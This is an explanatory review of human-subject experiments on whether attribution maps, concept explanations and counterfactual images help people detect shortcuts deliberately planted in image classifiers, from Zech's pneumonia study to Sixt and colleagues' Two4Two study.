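# Human-subject tests of finding planted shortcuts in vision models with concept explanations

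## What is a planted-shortcut test, and what do participants see?

A planted-shortcut test measures whether people learn something true about an image classifier from an explanation of it. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers train the classifier to rely on a feature that has nothing to do with the task, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray. They then show people an explanation of the classifier and ask what the classifier relies on. Because the researchers planted the feature, they can mark the answers right or wrong.

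Such tests belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make trained models understandable to people. The field invents many techniques but tests few of them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, or 0.7%, reported some form of human study. Their keyword search will have missed some of these studies, but hardly enough to change the conclusion that they are rare.

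### Shortcuts, and why good accuracy can hide them

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Judging whether a connection is meaningful requires knowledge of the subject, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag is clinically unrelated to the patient's age, but if it appears only on the X-rays of one age group, a classifier can learn to use the tag instead of the bones.

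Medicine has a well-documented case of a real shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using anything in the images themselves, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed data. The network trained on both hospitals got 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

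Scores within each hospital are more telling, because knowing the hospital doesn't help there. The same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from either place. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

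Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because that data included only 39 pneumonia cases, but it is clear enough that a stronger shortcut raised the network's score on the training hospitals and lowered it elsewhere.

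Good test accuracy can mislead. Developers usually split one collection of images into training and test sets, and Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the test set then often contains the same shortcut as the training set. The model keeps scoring well until it meets data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In an absurd example from a study led by Dartmouth Health researchers, networks could predict from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether a patient abstained from beer or refried beans. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists more ordinary cases, including chest drains, which stand in for a collapsed lung because they are used to treat it, and scanner identity, which predicts hip fracture.

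### Building a model with a known flaw

Real shortcuts make poor test material because nobody fully knows what they are, so researchers plant their own. Even Zech and colleagues could not work out everything that tied their networks to particular hospitals.

The usual way to plant a feature is to alter the training images of one class. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all pre-puberty patients, and in other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, used a dataset of birds and dogs and put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the caption matched the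 object. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, generated their pictures from scratch with Two4Two, a program that draws two species of abstract animal and can tie colour or shape to the species.

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger feature and a wrong output, and planting one requires few altered images. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted some trojans by adding a small patch to one training image in 3,000 and giving that image a false label. For others they changed only labels, so that the network learned, for instance, to call images containing a fork "cicada".

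After planting the shortcut, the researchers train the classifier in the ordinary way. Then they have to check that it learned the shortcut, because a model does not always use a shortcut that is in its training data. In Kim and colleagues' test, even when the word "cab" appeared on every picture of a cab, the network relied mostly on the picture, though for cucumbers it sometimes relied on the caption. They tested this with photographs without captions, on which a model that depends on captions should do badly. Researchers can also do the opposite and show the model only the shortcut. The bird-or-dog network classified empty skies and empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy. A third check is to change one attribute at a time and watch the output, as Sixt and colleagues did. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* applied the same idea to shortcuts that nobody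 had planted, swapping the left-or-right markers between X-rays and comparing the effect with that of swapping random patches of the same size.

Adebayo and colleagues turned the check into a number, the spurious score. Take images that lack the feature and that the model does not already assign to the linked class, add the feature to each, and count the share that move to that class. As a formula:

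$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\big[\arg\max f(x^{+c}) = j \;\big|\; \arg\max f(x) \neq j\big]$$

Here *f* is the model, *c* the planted feature, *j* the class linked to it, *x* an image without the feature, and *x*⁺ᶜ the same image with the feature added. "Arg max" gives the class with the highest score. The condition on the right excludes images that the model already puts in class *j* without the feature, since they cannot move there and counting them would inflate the result.

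In an invented example, experimenters have linked a hospital tag to the pre-puberty class. They take 200 untagged X-rays that the model places in other age groups, paste the tag onto each and run the model again. If the model now classifies 180 as pre-puberty, its score is 180/200 = 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, so this one would count as spurious. They called a model "normal" if its score stayed below 0.1 for every class and all three planted features.

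A high score shows that adding the feature is enough to change most predictions. It doesn't show what the model does when the feature is absent, and the invented classifier may classify untagged hands well. So a participant who answers that the classifier looks at the bones might be partly right and still have missed the tag.

Once the experimenters have confirmed the flaw, they recruit participants, explain the task and show them the model's behaviour in some form. Some studies also vary whether participants hear beforehand which shortcuts the model might rely on.

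### What participants see

At minimum, participants see an image and the class that the model assigned to it. One group in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues saw only this.

An example grid shows ordinary input images arranged by the model's output score, with no further explanation. Sixt and colleagues designed one with 50 images in ten rows and five columns. The columns run from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. If the model uses colour, the colours should shift from one side of the grid to the other, and viewers have to notice this themselves.

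An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a heat map over one image that scores how much each region contributed to the output. The basic version uses a derivative. Let *h*ₖ(*x*) be the model's raw score for class *k* on image *x*. For the pixel at position (*a*, *b*) the map shows

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

or its absolute size, that is, how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Two common refinements are SmoothGrad, which averages such maps over many copies of the image with random noise added, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one.

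Each map covers a single picture, so, as Kim and colleagues note, anyone who wants to know how a model treats a whole class has to go through the maps one at a time and generalise. A map also marks a location without showing which property there matters to the model. A highlighted patch on an animal's body is equally good evidence for colour, texture and shape.

Concept explanations are meant to close that gap by using properties that people can recognise. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user chooses. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Around 30 pictures per concept were enough in one of their experiments. The network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its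 activations, at some inner layer *l*. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side, so it represents the direction of "more striped" inside the network.

TCAV next takes each zebra image and asks whether a small step along that direction raises the zebra score. With *f*ₗ(*x*) for the activations of image *x* at layer *l*, and *h*ₗ,ₖ for the function that turns those activations into the score for class *k*, the sensitivity is

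$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the class images *X*ₖ for which it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If the zebra score rises along the striped direction for 85 zebra images out of 100 (invented numbers again), the TCAV score is 0.85. The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. A meaningless set of pictures would also yield a direction and a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

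Participants see a bar chart of scores, with one bar per concept. Someone has to think of each concept and collect pictures of it first, so if nobody does this for hospital tags, the chart has no bar for them.

Discovered concepts don't have to be named in advance, because an algorithm extracts them from the network's activations. Sixt and colleagues split the activations of one layer into ten components and kept the five that correlated most with the output. Their participants saw each component as rows of example images with regions highlighted, and had to work out what the images had in common. Other designs present concepts alongside a single decision. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants saw a railway scene, the AI's decision about it and five concept images.

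A counterfactual image is a version of an image altered so that the model's output changes. Sixt and colleagues made theirs with an invertible network, one that can run backwards from its internal features to a picture. The network converts an image *x* into features *z* = φ(*x*), and a linear classifier with weights *w* computes the score from *z*. Adding a multiple of the weights to the features and running the network in reverse gives

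$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

which is a new picture whose score differs from the old one by exactly α*w*ᵀ*w*. Participants see a row of such pictures, with the animal changing step by step from one class towards the other. Whatever changes along the row should be what the model responds to.

Another type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the model's error for a given test image. It estimates how much that error would change if one training image counted for more. Exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler linear model that imitates the original. If the test image is an X-ray with a tag and all the top-ranked training images also have tags, that is a strong hint that the model relies on the tag. Viewers get this hint only if they choose a tagged X-ray as the test image.

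All these displays explain a finished model from outside. In a few studies, such as *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants instead inspect a model built to be interpretable and mark which of the image patches or named concepts it computes with look suspect.

### What counts as success

The studies asked participants different questions, which makes their good results hard to compare.

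| Question | Form of the answer | Chance level | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this feature relevant to the system? | Relevant or irrelevant, for each feature | 50% | Sixt and colleagues |
| How important were the image and the caption? | Two ratings out of 10; the higher one should go to what the model used | 50% | Kim and colleagues |
| Which of these is the trigger? | One of eight options | 12.5% | Casper and colleagues |
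| Would you recommend this model? | 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) | None | Adebayo and colleagues in 2020, Adebayo and colleagues in 2022 |

Asking participants to mark each feature as relevant or irrelevant catches false alarms, where a participant thinks the model relies on a feature it does not use. The 50% baseline applies to someone who guesses at random. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, three of the five features mattered to the model, so a participant who ticked "relevant" every time would have scored 60% without learning anything. Separate results for each feature are more informative than the average.

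Multiple choice has a low chance level, which makes success easier to tell from luck. Casper and colleagues showed computer-generated images meant to reveal the trojan's trigger and asked 100 people per method to pick the trigger from eight candidates. But recognising a strawberry among eight options is easier than looking at an unfamiliar model and coming up with "strawberry" unprompted, and the second task is closer to what an engineer has to do.

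Willingness to recommend resembles a real decision most closely and is the hardest to interpret. To give a low rating, a participant has to notice the shortcut and also regard it as a reason to reject the model. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew that it was biased. A rating of 3 could therefore come from a participant who missed the tag or from one who saw it and didn't mind. Because ratings have no chance level, they can be interpreted only by comparison with ratings for a clean model and ratings from people who had no explanation. Both studies by Adebayo's group also asked participants for their reasons, which helps in interpreting the ratings.

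### Why the test needs a comparison condition

Suppose that 80% of participants (another invented figure) find the hospital tag after studying attribution maps. They also saw the tag on the X-rays themselves and may have seen the model's predictions, and either could have been enough without the maps. Only a comparison with a second group that gets everything except the maps can show what the maps added.

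Participants may judge a model without relying on the explanation. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants saw attribution maps but still judged models primarily by their predictions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that in image tasks, human intuition can make up for a poor explanation. The images themselves can also reveal the shortcut. Sixt and colleagues criticize an earlier dataset, made by pasting cut-out objects onto textures, because the pictures look so artificial that participants easily suspect the background.

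The right comparison depends on the claim. Comparing against a group that sees only predictions tests whether an explanation is better than none. Sixt and colleagues argue for a stronger baseline, because anyone with access to a model can feed it images and look at the outputs. Twitter users did this when they discovered that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour. Sixt and colleagues therefore used the example grid, which takes almost no effort to make, and gave every group the same number of images to keep the comparison fair.

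The same logic applies to tests without human participants. Casper and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture and uses no information about the model. Most methods struggled to match the trigger's known position better than the filter did. A heat map can look sensible just because it follows the outlines of objects.

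The comparison must also leave room for improvement. If nearly everyone finds the feature from the grid, no explanation can do much better, so a tie is weak evidence about the explanation. Sixt and colleagues therefore first tested 50 people with the grid alone to make sure that at least one planted feature was hard to find.

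## Can people tell from attribution maps which feature a model uses?

In early tests, people mostly could not tell from attribution maps which feature a model used, or they noticed something odd in the maps and did not act on it. Most of this evidence comes from two studies, published in 2017 and 2020. Much of the argument for concept explanations still starts from them, and later writers have sometimes described them incorrectly.

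### The caption experiment

In *TCAV* (2017), later retitled *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Gilmer and colleagues trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each network's training captions had a different level of noise. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead, and at 100% the captions were useless. The researchers estimated what each network relied on by testing it on pictures without captions.

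Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged the networks from attribution maps. The researchers tested two kinds of map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, on only the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker saw one network and did six tasks in random order, one for each combination of class and map type. Each task showed four photographs with their maps. The worker used a ten-point scale to rate how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, then rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

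Workers using the maps identified the right feature 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifty workers did six tasks each, so even if all 300 judgements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 58%. The 50% baseline is also rough, since two ratings on a ten-point scale can tie. In more than half of the conditions, though, workers' ratings for the picture and the caption either did not differ significantly or were higher for the wrong one.

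Workers said they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so an engineer could not have used their confidence to identify the correct judgements. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led workers to the right feature, the other did not, so a user would have had to know beforehand which kind to trust.

The mistakes about cabs were false alarms, because the network relied on the picture for that class at every noise level. Workers who saw maps of the 0%-noise network rated the caption as more important than the picture, and those who saw maps of the 100%-noise network saw no difference between the two. This may be because letters have many sharp edges, so a map that follows edges will highlight a caption whether or not the network uses it. Casper and colleagues compared attribution maps with an edge detector because they suspected that the maps behave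 this way.

The experiment had no group without maps. This is a weakness for the cab images, because workers without maps might well have guessed correctly that a picture classifier uses the picture. The maps may have made people less accurate.

### The missing TCAV group

Kim and colleagues computed TCAV scores for the same four networks to show the method's value. The scores closely followed the estimated truth. For cabs, the picture concept scored high throughout. For cucumbers, its score rose with the caption noise, as did the network's accuracy on photographs without captions. But the researchers read these scores themselves. The 50 workers all saw attribution maps but no TCAV scores.

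In a later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe the same 50-person study and write that users given TCAV scores were "almost always" able to tell what the model relied on. They attribute this result to the TCAV paper, but that paper reports no group given TCAV scores. They also present the 52% figure as a share of users, when it is a share of judgements. They describe one network as relying on the text and the other on the object, although both relied on the object for cabs.

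Been Kim co-wrote both papers, so there could be an unpublished follow-up. More likely, the researchers' own interpretation of the scores was later misreported as a result about users.

The researchers tested attribution maps on people but TCAV only on networks, so anyone who relies on the review will wrongly conclude that people tried both and did far better with concepts. Workers might well have found a TCAV chart easy, since they would only have had to compare the heights of two bars, one for the picture and one for the caption. The chart would also have given them the two candidate answers, but the workers with maps knew those too, so a direct comparison would have been fair, though nobody made one. A later repeat of the caption test replaced the workers with an AI judge, so it doesn't show whether people do better with concepts.

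### Quality testers for a dog-breed model

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to make a decision about the model. Before that, they checked by computer whether attribution maps marked a planted background at all, using the bird-or-dog network that had classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy.

The team compared each map with an ideal one that put all its weight on the background and none on the animal. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Gradient (the plain derivative map), SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored 0.62, 0.63 and 0.70. The team also tried a more forgiving target, which weighted the background by the same method's map of the background without the animal. Against that target the three scored between 0.83 and 0.85, meaning that the maps of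 a dog in bamboo looked much like maps of bamboo.

The participants judged a different model, which sorted dogs into ten breeds, so the 97% figure does not apply to it. Each breed had its own planted background in the training images, such as a canyon for beagles, blue sky for Chihuahuas, a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. This planting was as thorough as for the first model.

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Each question showed dogs of four breeds, with the model's predictions and the attribution maps, and asked participants to rate whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They then picked a reason from four prepared answers or wrote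 their own. They answered 21 questions, plus one repeated question to check their attention.

The ratings for the normal model and the shortcut model were as follows.

| Map type | Normal model: median (mean) | Shortcut model: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people fail to identify defective models from attributions. This is slightly too strong for Gradient and SmoothGrad, since participants rated the shortcut model more than a point and a half lower than the normal one on average. The conclusion holds for Integrated Gradients, with which participants rated the shortcut model slightly above the normal one. The model was the same for every type of map, so the type of map evidently affected people's decisions. Yet Integrated Gradients had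 matched the planted background best of the three on the bird-or-dog network, which raises some doubt about automatic evaluation.

It is harder to tell how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings, because every participant had them. A tester might have become suspicious of a pug on a highway without looking at a map.

### Noticing the background without rejecting the model

When asked to explain their ratings of the shortcut model, most participants with each type of map chose the answer that the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. This was true even of those with Integrated Gradients, whose median rating was a neutral 3. Most participants had therefore noticed that something was wrong, but ratings ranged widely, and some people still recommended the model.

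Participants gave much lower ratings to a model trained on random labels, with medians of 1 or 2, and overwhelmingly cited the model's predictions as their reason. The same happened with a model whose last layer the researchers had reset to random values, and with a normal model that had to classify breeds it had not been trained on.

This comparison somewhat overstates what participants could tell from the maps. A network trained on random labels can only guess among the ten breeds, so most of its answers are wrong. People who recognise the breeds will notice this, and the maps would have helped them little. In a separate computer test, the team flipped 10% of the labels in the bird-or-dog data and compared maps of the same mislabelled image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and one with the wrong label. The maps were nearly indistinguishable, with SSIM values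 from 0.73 to 0.99.

Participants had no such clue about the shortcut model. The test images kept the planted backgrounds, so its predictions were presumably mostly right. Participants saw correct breed names next to maps that highlighted the area around the dog instead of the dog itself, and many chose ratings in the middle of the scale. That was understandable, because the maps showed something odd but not what errors it would cause. Seeing the model mislabel a picture of a pug on a sofa might have settled the matter, but participants never saw its predictions on images without the shortcut.

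*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation tools on non-experts and found that the better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it. Most of that effect depended on whether they perceived the model as biased. Unfairness is a more familiar fault than a bamboo background, so the result applies only loosely here. But it is consistent with the idea that testers understood the map and did not see it as evidence of a defect.

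Adebayo and colleagues also warned that the reliance on predictions might come from the choice of task. Many people can check a dog's breed by eye, and the participants also had a short guide to the ten breeds. In a task such as estimating bone age from an X-ray, few people could check the model's prediction, and it was unclear what they would rely on instead.

### What newer tests have found

Adebayo's group added the missing control group in 2022. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them, while people with no explanation gave it a 4. The effect was small, and people with the maps did not clearly reject the model. The maps also marked planted features in models that did not use them, the same kind of false alarm as with the cab captions. *Feature salience* (2026), which reports experiments with watermarks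 and image lightness, suggests that this happens because explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not how informative it is for the task.

The closest thing to a field test involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and their team gave them real cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked for a diagnosis. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the team biased some of the models on purpose, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians saw only the AI's ratings, and the other half also saw a heat map over the X-ray.

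That "pneumonia" model was a network trained to predict age. In an example published by the University of Michigan, the map highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient who did not have pneumonia. None of these are lung tissue, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that a second model linked excess weight to heart failure, and that its map highlighted body fat.

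Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The maps therefore recovered about a fifth of the loss, but this difference was too small to distinguish from chance in this trial.

The clinicians had expertise that the dog-breed task did not require, but the model still misled them. However, the trial measured their diagnoses, and they did not have to state what the model relied on. A clinician could have noticed the highlighted spine and followed the AI anyway, or taken the map for a blurry but normal picture of where the model looked. Age does not appear in one particular place on an X-ray, so to infer from highlighted vertebrae that the model is estimating age, a clinician has to know that bone density falls with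 age and suspect that the model uses this. Jabbour similarly said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates about the model.

Few studies have directly tested whether people can tell from attribution maps which feature a model uses. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps found in a February 2024 search. Only five had participants report whether a model relied on an artefact or say whether they would recommend the model. Three of these are the caption experiment and the two studies by Adebayo's group. Other studies approached bias indirectly, for instance by having people predict the model's outputs.

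In the wider literature, 55.3% of the 47 studies that had a baseline without maps found some benefit, but null results and harm were common. The choice of attribution method made surprisingly little difference overall, which is a reason not to conclude much from the difference between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients among 54 people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that in one of the larger experiments, with 1,150 participants and a scenario about detecting bias, people predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately with uninformative maps than with no maps.

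Müller also found that maps usually helped people judge the AI only where its prediction was wrong, and judge the image only where the prediction was right. Both patterns limit how useful maps are for finding shortcuts. A model tested on images that still contain its shortcut is mostly right, so the quality tester gets little from the map. A clinician needs help most when the shortcut has caused a wrong prediction, but those are the cases where maps tended not to help with judging images.

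Part of the difficulty comes from the method itself, because an attribution map can only highlight what is in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to identify sheep by a red patch planted in the training images. When shown a sheep without the patch, the network called it a cow. Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method, could not mark the missing patch that caused the error. The participants in 2020 had an easier case because the planted background was in every image. Someone investigating a real failure will often start from an image like the sheep, which the model got wrong because the shortcut was missing.

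If attribution maps are pooled over many images, people don't have to generalise from single pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) ranked parts of the image, such as eyes, by how much attribution they received across a whole test set. The researchers planted a watermark in the training images, and it began to stand out in the ranking once about 15% of the images had it. The networks also kept using eyes and other real features, so these appeared in the ranking alongside the watermark. The test was automatic, and the researchers already knew to look for the watermark.

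## Do concept explanations reveal shortcuts better than a plain grid of example images?

In the study by Sixt and colleagues, people who studied discovered concepts did far worse than people who studied a plain grid of example images, judging 32% of the features correctly compared with 81%. Counterfactual images did about as well as the grid overall, at 85%, and more people found the planted colour shortcut with them. The concept group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the display's failure to help can't fully explain their result.

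### Two animals made of blocks

Two4Two, the program that drew the pictures, is named after the animals' build: two legs, four blocks of spine, two more legs. One pair of legs is always extended in the same position. The other pair can be anywhere along a stretch of the spine, and its position is given by a number from 0 to 1. This pair is pulled in towards the middle of the body in the species called Peeky and pushed outwards in the one called Stretchy. At 0.5, the legs are level with the last block of the spine.

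Leg values go up to 0.52 for Peekies and start at 0.48 for Stretchies. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two species are equally common, and neither a person nor a network can tell them apart by their legs.

The animals range in colour from red to blue, and within the overlap the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. A network that uses colour can therefore correctly classify some of these animals where it would otherwise have to guess. Further from the overlap the colours gradually even out, so an obvious Peeky may be any colour, which makes the shortcut hard for people to see.

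The researchers also tied block shape to the species, but in a different way. Obvious Peekies (leg positions up to 0.45) have mostly cubic blocks and obvious Stretchies (0.55 and above) have mostly round ones, while the shapes are evenly mixed in between. Shape therefore adds nothing to what the legs already show. Background colour and posture (how the animal bends and turns) have no connection with the species.

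The team first tried the experiment with photographs of celebrities. Schüßler, one of the study's two lead authors, reports in the dissertation *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision* that participants' existing knowledge of faces affected their reasoning, and that the paper on this version failed peer review. People have no existing knowledge of Peekies and can learn to recognise them within minutes.

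The colour shortcut was hard to find from the grid alone. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) reports a test of an early version of the dataset, in which 30 people saw a grid of 150 images. In that test, 83% of participants saw that leg position mattered, but only 43% found a colour shortcut. The pretest for the main study gave similar results. Of the 43 people whose answers the team kept, 86% recognised that the legs mattered, 74% that shape mattered and 49% that colour mattered.

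### What the model had learned

The network classified 96.7% of test images correctly. To find out what it relied on, the researchers compared pairs of images that differed in only one attribute. They recorded how often the predicted species flipped and the median size of the change in the raw score. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in score changes explained by a straight-line relationship with the attribute. When R² is near 1, changing the attribute moves the score in a predictable direction, but when it is near 0, the score may still move in either direction.

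| Attribute | Predictions flipped | Median score change | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Posture: bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Posture: turning | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Leg position clearly has the largest effect on the network's predictions, and colour is clearly second. A random change in leg position leaves the species unchanged about half the time, so even a network that used leg position alone would flip its prediction only about 50% of the time.

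Shape is a borderline case. The answer key, fixed before the researchers collected data, counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. But changing the shape flipped barely more predictions than bending the animal did, and it moved the score less than bending or turning. Only R² separates shape from bending, because changing the shape pushes the score in a fairly consistent direction, while bending can push it either way.

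The researchers asked participants how relevant each feature was "for the system", which could mean either that the network has learned a rule about the feature or that the feature affects its decisions. Shape is weakly relevant in the first sense, but posture is about as relevant as shape in the second.

The ranking of the displays doesn't depend on how shape is scored. Leaving shape out gives 83% for counterfactuals, 78% for the grid and 32% for concepts. Counting "irrelevant" as the right answer for shape gives 68%, 64% and 39%, respectively.

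### The three displays

Each participant saw one display with 50 images. In the example grid, each of the five columns covered a fifth of the range of scores.

The discovered concepts came from a technique by Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. It starts from an inner layer of the network, where each picture has become a coarse map of positions, 8 by 8 in this case, with a long list of numbers at each position. Put all these lists into one big matrix *V*, one row per position per picture, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

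$$V \approx SP$$

Each row of *P* is a direction in the network's internal space, which the method calls a concept. The matching column of *S* records how strongly each position in each picture points in that direction. To show a concept to a person, one picks pictures with high values in that column and highlights the positions where those values occur.

Sixt and colleagues kept five of ten components, and even those correlated only weakly with the model's score, from 0.21 to 0.34. Squaring these correlations shows that each component accounted for 4% to 12% of the variation in the score. A participant who understood one of these concepts perfectly would therefore still have learned only a little about how the model decides.

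Counterfactual images are much more closely linked to the decision. The score is a weighted sum of the network's features, so adding α times the weights *w* to the features changes the score by exactly α*w*ᵀ*w*.

Setting α = (*s* − *f*(*x*)) / *w*ᵀ*w* therefore changes an image's score from *f*(*x*) to a target *s*, and the invertible network turns the new features back into an image.

As a toy example, suppose there are only two features, with weights 2 and 1, and an animal has feature values 1 and −1. Its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. A step of α = −1 changes the feature values to −1 and −2. Since *w*ᵀ*w* = 2² + 1² = 5, this step lowers the score by 5, to −4, and flips the species. *ECINN* (2021) describes a similar way of making counterfactuals.

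Participants in this group saw rows of five pictures, in the same layout as the grid. Each row showed versions of a real animal at five scores, but not the original animal.

Unlike the other two displays, the concept display did not sort pictures by the model's score, so only the grid and counterfactual groups could see how the score changed from one picture to another. The researchers considered labelling the concept display's rows "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy", but the components correlated so weakly with the score that each row would have contained both species.

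### Who took part

The team preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They predicted that people would do better with counterfactuals than with the grid, and worse with concepts. Sixt had developed the counterfactual method, so the team had some interest in its success.

Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and had to have fluent English and an academic degree. They watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and their own display, and took comprehension tests. For each of the five attributes, they chose "relevant" or "irrelevant" and explained their choice in writing. Pay averaged £11.45 an hour, including a bonus of £0.40 for each right answer.

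The survey automatically removed 145 people for reasons such as skipping a video or failing a test twice, and the team replaced them until each group had 80. Two annotators then read the written answers and dropped 48 more people who had pasted the same text repeatedly or badly misunderstood the task, leaving 192 of the 240.

The annotators dropped 9 people from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. Removing confused people probably raised a group's average, so the exclusions should have helped the counterfactual and concept groups more than the grid group. They don't explain the concept group's low score. Even if all 21 people dropped from that group had answered every question correctly, the average of the full 80 would have been only 50%. But the 3.7-point lead of counterfactuals over the grid is small enough for the exclusions to have produced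 it.

### Results by attribute

The preregistered tests confirmed the prediction about concepts (p < 0.001) but not the one about counterfactuals (p = 0.441). In his thesis summary, Sixt (2024) calls the result "only a partial improvement" over the baseline.

Another reason not to make much of the 3.7-point difference between the grid and the counterfactuals is that two groups shown the same kind of grid differed by twice as much. The pretest group averaged 73.4%, while the grid group in the main study averaged 80.8%.

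The results also differ between attributes, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of each group that called each attribute relevant, so high numbers are good in the first three rows and bad in the last two.

| Attribute | In the answer key | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59% | 82% | 32% |
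| Shape | Relevant | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 4% | 21% | 81% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 30% | 29% | 68% |

More people recognised that leg position and colour mattered with counterfactuals than with the grid, but more also wrongly said the background mattered. All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although the team had not preregistered these comparisons.

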